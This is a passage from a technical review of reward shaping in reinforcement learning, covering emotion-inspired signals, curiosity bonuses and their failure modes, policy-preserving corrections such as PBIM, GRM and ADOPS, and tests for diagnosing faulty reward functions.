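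The emotional agent took an average of 99,358 steps before it found the best path, compared with 110,190 for ordinary Q-learning (p = 0.02). The number of steps per episode did not differ significantly. But the ordinary agent could move only one cell per step and needed at least 12 steps to reach the goal, while the emotional agent could reach it in six. The emotional agent's share of random moves also fell from about 30% to 10% over time, while each ordinary agent's share stayed fixed at a value between 10% and 90%. Reducing an ordinary agent's randomness on a simple schedule might have produced the same gain.

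Human emotion can supply the reward too. Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues (2022), in *Play with Emotion*, used a racing game for which players had rated their own arousal, meaning how stirred up they felt. The program took the average ratings of 27 expert players as a target. At each moment it estimated the agent's "arousal" from the five most similar situations in the players' data, and gave a reward that depended on

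(1 − |estimate − target|)²

If the experts' arousal at that point in the race was 0.7 and the estimate for the agent was 0.5, this score was 0.64. The reward was the average score so far.

Barthet and colleagues report that the agents reproduced the arousal pattern accurately. Agents also drove better when the program favoured exploring from states with a good match. Part of that improvement may have come from the experts' driving, since all 27 had achieved the maximum score and a good match could lead the agent into situations experts had been in.

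The designer expresses a preference by choosing the players and the target. Arousal measures how intense a feeling is, not whether it is pleasant, so a high rating could mean excitement or fear. A heart-rate sensor would have the same limitation. If the designer rewarded high arousal instead of closeness to a target, the agent might learn to drive in ways that frightened people.

### Emotions as learning settings

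*Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (Tiwari, December 2025) uses three signals to adjust PPO during training without changing the reward. "Stress" is a running average of results that were worse than expected, and it raises the learning rate. "Curiosity" is a running average of errors in predicting the next state, and it controls how random the policy is. "Confidence" is high when value estimates are steady, and it limits how far each update can change the policy.

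Tiwari tested the method with five runs per setting. In a 20 × 20 maze with a reward only at the goal, it succeeded 88.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for PPO with a curiosity bonus and 12.4% for PPO alone. In a pole-balancing task, Tiwari tripled gravity and doubled the pole's mass after 500 episodes. After the change, the method succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.1% for PPO with the curiosity bonus and 18.6% for PPO alone.

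The second comparison is weak because PPO's learning rate had fallen almost to zero by the time gravity changed, so it could hardly adapt. The learning rate under EILS was

0.0003 × [1 + 5 tanh(stress)]

A stress of 3.5 multiplied the learning rate by almost six. Stress settled at about 4 after the agent recovered, so the learning rate stayed close to its maximum. A fixed, higher learning rate might therefore have worked as well. A version without the stress signal failed the test, but Tiwari gives no figures for it.

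Tiwari attributes the maze result to the policy becoming less random once the agent has learned a region, but the published formula makes it more random. The paper also describes a third test, in which the values of two keys are reversed, but gives no results for it.

These signals let the designer control how quickly the agent responds to failure, but not which outcomes it prefers. A robot with EILS would still learn to cross the carpet if the task reward favoured the short route.

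### Changing the weights on goals

Liu and colleagues (August 2026) use the word "emotion" for a change in priorities. Their agent has several goals, each with its own value estimate and a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It takes the action with the highest weighted sum of values. Suppose picking fruit is worth 5 for achievement and −1 for energy, while fetching a battery is worth 1 for achievement and 6 for energy. With weights of 0.9 on achievement and 0.1 on energy, the agent picks the fruit, which scores 4.4 to the battery's 1.5. With the weights reversed, it fetches the battery, which scores 5.5 to the fruit's −0.4.

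The agent first learned to act under every fixed set of weights. Liu and colleagues then froze what it had learned and trained a second network to choose new weights at every step. This network received a reward of 1 for each step the game continued and nothing for fruit or batteries. Changing the weights therefore doesn't add an emotional reward to the agent's other rewards.

The test used a 3 × 3 grid with one fruit tree and one box of batteries. Every action used one unit of energy, and the game ended when the agent ran out of energy or asked for help. The table gives averages over 200,000 games.

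| Method | Steps | Fruit collected | Games in which it asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained directly to keep the game going | 16.00 | 0.09 | 3% |
| Learned weights | 14.97 | 1.37 | 64% |
| Rule: energy first while batteries remain | 14.53 | 1.24 | 100% |
| Best fixed weights, half and half | 12.88 | 1.75 | 100% |
| Rule: energy first when energy is low | 11.81 | 1.47 | 90% |

The learned weights kept the game going longer than any fixed weights, but only slightly longer than the better hand-written rule. The network may have learned something close to that rule. In 93.3% of the states where it gave nearly all the weight to achievement, no batteries were left.

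The requests for help show a problem with the goal. Asking for help and running out of energy both end the game, so the goal gave the second network no reason to prefer asking. The agent trained directly on the same goal almost never asked. A designer who wants a robot to call for help before its battery dies should include that in the goal.

The designer sets preferences in two places, the list of goals and the reward that trains the weights. As with learned shaping weights, a preference for a clean carpet lasts only if that reward accounts for carpet crossings as well as deliveries.

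Neither experiment shows that an agent feels anything. Tiwari's "stress" is an average of errors, and Liu and colleagues say they make no claim about subjective feeling.

### How curiosity bonuses work and go wrong

Curiosity is the emotion-like signal with the most practical use. A curiosity bonus rewards an agent for reaching states that are new to it or that it can't yet predict, so it has something to learn from before it first finds the task reward. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) describes several kinds. The simplest counts visits and gives a larger bonus for rarely visited states. Another trains a model to predict what will happen next and uses the model's errors as the bonus. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to copy the output of another network with fixed random weights. The copy is usually poor for unfamiliar states,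 and the agent receives the error as a bonus.

The designer expresses a preference by choosing what counts as "new" and how much weight to give the bonus. A bonus based on cell counts encourages the delivery robot to visit new parts of the building. One based on errors in predicting camera images encourages it to look for unfamiliar sights, even those unrelated to deliveries.

An agent can get stuck on something that stays unpredictable. This is called the noisy TV problem, after an experiment in which an agent became absorbed by a screen showing random images. Suppose a screen like this stands next to the delivery robot's starting point and gives a bonus b at every step. Watching it forever earns 10b, while the short route earns 0.729 from the task, so any bonus above 0.073 can keep the robot from delivering the parcel if the route itself offers nothing new. The problem also arose naturally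 when a programmer trained an agent to play *Pokémon*, because of the game's animated scenery.

A bonus based on visit counts avoids this trap because it shrinks each time the agent returns. RND is also less vulnerable to random images, but it can encourage risk-taking once the agent has seen everything that is easy to reach. Researchers called this behaviour "dancing with skulls" when they saw it in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

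Designers can reduce the weight on the bonus until the unwanted behaviour stops, but this makes the bonus less useful for exploration and doesn't guarantee that the best policy for the task is unchanged.

### Taking the bonus back

Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) lets the agent keep its bonuses until the last move of an episode and then subtracts them all. Because the subtraction comes later, the program has to increase it to make up for discounting. If Fₙ is the bonus on move n, counting from 0, and the episode has N moves, the last move's shaping reward is

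−Σ Fₙ/γ^(N−1−n)

where the sum runs over all the earlier moves. The last move earns no bonus of its own.

Generalised reward matching (GRM), which Forbes and colleagues introduce in the same paper, lets the designer choose when to subtract each bonus. The program can also spread a subtraction over several moves. The table shows both methods applied to the delivery robot's short route, with a bonus of 0.1 on every move. The version of GRM in the table subtracts each bonus one move later, or at the end of the episode if that comes first.

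| Method | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.344 |
| PBIM | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.372 | 0 |
| GRM, one move later | 0.1 | −0.011 | −0.011 | −0.111 | 0 |

Forbes and colleagues proved that both methods preserve the optimal policies under certain conditions. Episodes must end, and a bonus must not depend on actions the agent takes after earning it. Most curiosity bonuses meet the second condition, but bonuses for "empowerment", which measure how much influence the agent will have over future states, generally do not. GRM must also subtract each bonus exactly once in total, and never before the agent receives it. Forbes and colleagues also proved that GRM covers every potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policies.

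The long delay in PBIM is deliberate, so that the bonuses can encourage exploration before the agent learns that they cancel out in the end. But the agent may at first learn that the end of an episode is bad, which is unhelpful if that is where the goal is. A second version subtracts the average bonus from the bonus for each move, so that the final correction is about zero on average.

Both methods kept agents from settling on worse policies in small MiniGrid and cliff-walking tasks, and sometimes sped up learning. Long episodes are harder because discounting increases the penalty needed to cancel an earlier bonus. With γ = 0.99, canceling a bonus of 0.1 after 1,000 moves requires a penalty of about 2,300.

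### Limiting the bonus instead

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, proposed changing a bonus only when it would alter the choice of action. Their method, ADOPS, keeps separate value estimates for the task (V_E and Q_E) and for the bonuses (V_I). It first calculates

X = V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′)

X is the bonus that would make an action exactly as good as the current policy's average. If the action is worse than average for the task, ADOPS keeps the bonus just below X. Otherwise, ADOPS raises any lower bonus to X.

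Suppose the delivery robot normally takes the short route, and the only bonus is for the first step of the long route. Then X is 0.729 − 0.590 = 0.139. ADOPS leaves a bonus of 0.1 unchanged, but cuts a bonus of 0.3 to just under 0.139, so the short route stays slightly better. It does not subtract the remaining bonus later. ADOPS also works in tasks that never end and with bonuses that depend on future actions.

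The proof holds only if the value estimates are accurate and training does not settle on a policy that a change to one action in one state would clearly improve. But the estimates are usually poor early in training. If the robot has never found the goal and all its task estimates are zero, ADOPS treats every action as equally good for the task and raises the bonuses of the less interesting ones. This weakens the incentive to explore, so a variant called ADOPES starts with no correction and phases it in.

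*Montezuma's Revenge* is a hard test because it has few rewards and long episodes. In the 2025 experiments, Forbes and colleagues ran each version only once, and PBIM never scored a point. Both versions of GRM did significantly worse than uncorrected RND. PIES, which fades the bonus out, did well until the bonus approached zero halfway through training. Its scores then fell and never recovered.

All three versions of ADOPS beat these earlier corrections. Only ADOPES was significantly better than plain RND (p = 0.038), and that difference would not be significant after adjusting for the three versions tested. The experiments are good evidence that ADOPS preserves more of the benefit of curiosity than the other corrections, but weak evidence that it improves on an uncorrected bonus.

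### Paying for knowledge gained

Another approach treats what the agent has learned so far as part of its state. In *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), Lidayan and colleagues use a potential that depends on the agent's whole history. For the delivery robot, the potential could be the share of the building it has mapped so far. Without discounting, the robot earns reward for mapping a new room but nothing for entering it again.

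According to Bahrpeyma, the potential in ordinary reinforcement learning must have an upper limit and never fall as training proceeds. The bonus then eventually becomes too small to matter much. For any tolerance the designer chooses, the policy's task return will eventually come within that tolerance of the best possible and stay there. This guarantee is weaker than exact policy invariance and doesn't limit how long the process takes. The map has an upper limit because the robot can't map more than the whole building. A potential that counted every surprising image would not meet this condition, because a noisy television could keep raising it indefinitely.

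In meta-reinforcement learning, which aims to find a good way of learning across many tasks, a shaping reward preserves the best learning method if and only if it is potential-based in this larger state.

These corrections suit a designer who wants curiosity only to guide learning, but not one who wants the delivery robot to keep checking rooms for changes after training. PBIM and GRM would cancel the reward for checking, under ADOPS it would never justify a detour that lowers the task return, and a map of the building would eventually be complete. If regular checks matter in themselves, the designer should make them part of the task, for example by rewarding the robot for each room it inspects that day.

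## Testing what a shaped agent has learned to prefer

A delivery robot that keeps off the carpet at the end of training may do so because the reward makes the longer route around it best, because the robot hasn't finished learning, or because a fault in the program has added a preference nobody chose. Robots in these three cases behave alike when tested but may behave differently later. Some of the tests that tell the cases apart need no training.

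### Ranking whole trips before training

Knox and colleagues look for faults in a reward by comparing its ranking of trajectories, or complete runs of behaviour, with people's ranking of them. People find it hard to score a drive but often easy to say which of two drives is better. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives the example of a car that earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 when it crashes on the fifth. The drive totals 3 and staying parked totals 0, so the drive that ends in a crash ranks higher under this reward.

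The driving review found shaping in 13 of 19 publications, which described nine reward functions in enough detail for this test. Seven of the nine ranked a drive that crashes halfway above leaving the car parked. Knox and colleagues added up the rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. Discounting would usually favor the crashing drive even more, because the penalty for the crash comes after the rewards for progress.

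A reward can rank single drives correctly and still favor driving when the risk of a crash is too high. Suppose a successful drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is more than it would earn parked. Driving scores higher as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, the designer would need a crash penalty of about 100,000. The two driving rewards that passed the first test failed this one. Under the stricter of them, driving would still score higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the estimated rate for a drunk teenager.

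For the delivery robot, a person might rank four trips from best to worst: delivering by the long route, delivering across the carpet, standing still, and falling down the stairs. With a penalty of 0.5 per carpet cell, the long route returns 0.590, the carpet delivery returns −0.126, and standing still and falling both return 0, so the reward ranks a fall above a delivery across the carpet. With a penalty of 0.2, the carpet delivery returns 0.387, and the reward's ranking matches the person's except that standing still and falling are still tied. A penalty for falling would break the tie.

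*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this comparison into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives it as

(P − Q)/√[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs of trips that have the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number that tie only in the person's. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The robot's four trips make six pairs, which score 0.18 with the penalty of 0.5 and 0.91 with the penalty of 0.2. Every pair counts equally, so a mistake about falling downstairs lowers the score no more than a trivial one, and the designer should read the list of mismatches as well as the score.

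The coefficient can also test a learned reward. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used it to compare the rewards learned by several methods with the simulators' own rewards. One method, PEBBLE, scored 0.88 on a running task but 0.35 on a task where a simulated humanoid had to stand, so a designer can't assume that a method that does well on one task will do well on another.

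### What to record during training

The program should log the task reward and each shaping term separately, before any rescaling. Knox recommends plotting the task return against the shaped return. If the shaped return keeps rising while the task return falls, the agent has probably learned to earn shaping reward in a way that hurts its performance on the task. In the MiniGrid experiments by Khabibullaev and Dandekar, a graph of total reward alone would have made the looping agents look successful, because they collected 11.0 to 11.5 in undiscounted shaping reward per timed-out episode. With a potential built from the same distance, the figure was 2.05 to 2.50.

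When shaping is meant to create a lasting preference, the program should also log a separate measure, such as the number of carpet cells the robot enters per trip. If the task return falls but the carpet count doesn't, the robot is giving up task reward for something the designer didn't want.

Comparing a shaped agent with an unshaped one that has the same algorithm, training time and tuning effort shows what the shaping changed. If the shaping reward itself changes during training, Bahrpeyma recommends two more comparisons, one with the best fixed potential and one with the same method after freezing its updates. These help show whether a gain comes from changing the shaping reward or just from having one. He also asks for at least one experiment with a deliberately misleading signal.

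Each comparison needs many runs with different random seeds. In the MiniGrid wall task with the smaller view, the ten agents with the shortest-path potential had an average final success rate of 68%, but seven succeeded at least 94% of the time and the other three never learned. If three runs in ten fail like this, a designer who trains three agents has a 34% chance of seeing no failure, and one who trains ten has a 3% chance.

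Khabibullaev and Dandekar evaluated their agents on the task reward alone, using maps set aside for testing. They also tested policies with and without their usual randomness. With randomness, the unshaped agents in the lava task died in 1.8% of episodes and ran out of time in 22.2%. Without it, they never died but ran out of time in 38%, always while stuck in a loop. A designer should therefore count loops, timeouts and deaths separately, under the conditions in which the agent will work. The designer should also count deaths early in training separately, because a robot that ends up safe may have fallen down the stairs many times while learning.

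### Removing the shaping reward and changing the building

After training the robot, the designer can continue training two copies of it, one with the shaping reward and one without. If the shaping was only meant to guide learning, removing it should make no lasting difference. If a carpet penalty creates the preference for staying off the carpet, the copy without the penalty should eventually go back to the carpet and the other should stay off. If both go back, the penalty is too small or something is cancelling it.

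This test can take many trips. Suppose the robot values the short route at 0.387 when the penalty disappears, and each try moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the true return of 0.729. The estimate passes the long route's 0.590 on the ninth try. If the robot tries the short route once every 20 trips, that takes about 180 trips.

The next test uses a different building, where the designer can lengthen the routes, move the carpet or block the long route with boxes. It helps to run the trained robot there unchanged and to train a new robot there with the same reward. If only the old robot fails, it probably needs more varied training. If the new robot also fails after learning the task properly, the reward is at fault.

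### Faults in the program

A proof about a shaping formula applies to a program only if the program computes that formula. For a fixed potential, the designer can check this by adding up the discounted shaping rewards over each of several complete episodes, including some that end in failure. Every total should equal −Φ(s₀), whatever path the agent took. A learned potential can fail this test because a neural network rarely outputs exactly zero for a terminal state, so the program has to set that value to zero explicitly.

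Stored experience causes a less visible fault. Many algorithms store past moves and train on them repeatedly, but the potential may change after a move is stored. Suppose the potential of carpet cells was −0.5 when the robot took the short route, and the program later lowers it to −0.6. The table shows the shaping rewards for that trip under three ways of handling the stored moves.

| Move | Original rewards kept | Only the arrival potential updated | Both potentials updated |
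|---|---|---|---|
| 1, to bare floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, to carpet | −0.45 | −0.54 | −0.54 |
| 3, to carpet | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| 4, to the goal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Discounted total | 0 | −0.154 | 0 |

In the middle column, the penalty for entering the carpet uses the new potential, while the offsetting reward for leaving it uses the old one. The short route's return falls to 0.575, below the long route's 0.590, so a robot that learns from these rewards avoids the carpet. The 0.1 change in the potential has accidentally created this preference. If the potential had risen to −0.4, the same fault would have rewarded crossing the carpet.

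The other two methods also have drawbacks. The original rewards cancel over the trip that produced them, but a training batch mixes moves from many trips, made under different versions of the potential. Updating both potentials gives a valid shaping reward at any moment, but the robot's value estimates must be adjusted after every change. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which problem matters more. He suggests changing the potential only at intervals and clearing or reweighting the stored moves each time. Müller and Kudenko don't make clear whether they update their vision-language potential at one end of a stored move or both, so Bahrpeyma treats its guarantee as unconfirmed.

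Reward normalisation, which divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, can also stop shaping rewards from cancelling out. A constant divisor is harmless, but one that changes during a trip gives different weights to a penalty and the later bonus meant to cancel it. A shaping weight that changes with every move has the same effect. Normalising each term separately changes the ratio between them, so a carpet penalty of 0.2 may no longer be a fifth of the delivery reward. Clipping can do more damage. If the designer sets a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision and a reward of 1 for arriving, and the program clips every reward to between −1 and 1, a collision counts no more than an arrival.

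Programs can also mishandle time limits. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues tested the right treatment for each kind of limit on a simulated hopping robot. When the limit was part of the task, the agent observed how much time was left and learned to throw itself forward at the last moment and fall, which gained distance.

When the time limit only cut training episodes short, the program added the estimated value of the last state at each cut. An agent trained this way in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. The designer can check for this fault by running the trained agent well past its training limit.

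### Revising the reward by trial and error

When a test fails, designers usually adjust the reward and train again. All eight driving papers whose authors explained their process to Knox and colleagues had used this method. In a survey of 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92% had used it too.

In the main experiment, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. The agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its task was to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at every step. The reward function gave one number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

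Almost all participants (97%) shaped the reward, although the available algorithms could learn from the task reward alone. The correct policy was optimal under 83% of the final reward functions when food and water were in adjacent corners, but under only 47% when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that this was better than being thirsty. This made the agent's best policy to stay at the water and drink forever. Most participants (83%) ranked the states by how good they seemed, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

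Booth and colleagues then ran the participants' reward functions with three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several reward functions and whose final choice worked in the easy layout, 15 had discarded one that did much better with at least one of the algorithms. One participant's discarded reward function kept the agent fed for 138,092 of a million steps, while the chosen one kept it fed for 1,031. They call this overfitting, meaning that the reward function suits the designer's own test conditions and does worse elsewhere. But they didn't repeat the comparison with each participant's own algorithm and settings, so some participants may instead have misjudged their reward functions after a few noisy runs.

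Their computer experiments are better evidence. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by task performance. The rankings with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. When they compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. In the most extreme case, a reward function scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another, but chance exaggerated the gap. In 30 new runs with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000.

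Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for a shaping term that the designer keeps separate from the task reward, or when the agent's behaviour has changed the designer's mind about what the task is. Adjusting the task reward just because one algorithm learns it badly changes the problem to suit that algorithm. The designer can detect overfitting by testing the final reward on one algorithm and a few layouts that were not used to tune it.

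| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent circles or hovers near the goal | A bonus creates a positive cycle | Use a potential, or charge for moving back |
| The agent stands still | A penalty is too large or starts too early | Lower it or fade it in |
| Episodes end early in accidents | Ending the episode stops a penalty or refunds a negative potential | Penalise accidents and put up a barrier |
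| The preference disappears with more training | The term cancels or has faded out | Use a permanent penalty |
| A potential changes the final behaviour | γ is missing, a terminal potential isn't zero, or potential versions don't match | Check that the shaping rewards sum to −Φ(s₀), and update both ends of stored moves |
| The agent fails soon after the training time limit | The program treats a cut as a real ending | Add the estimated value of the last state |
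| The reward works with only one algorithm or layout | The designer tuned it to that case | Test it on others before settling on it |
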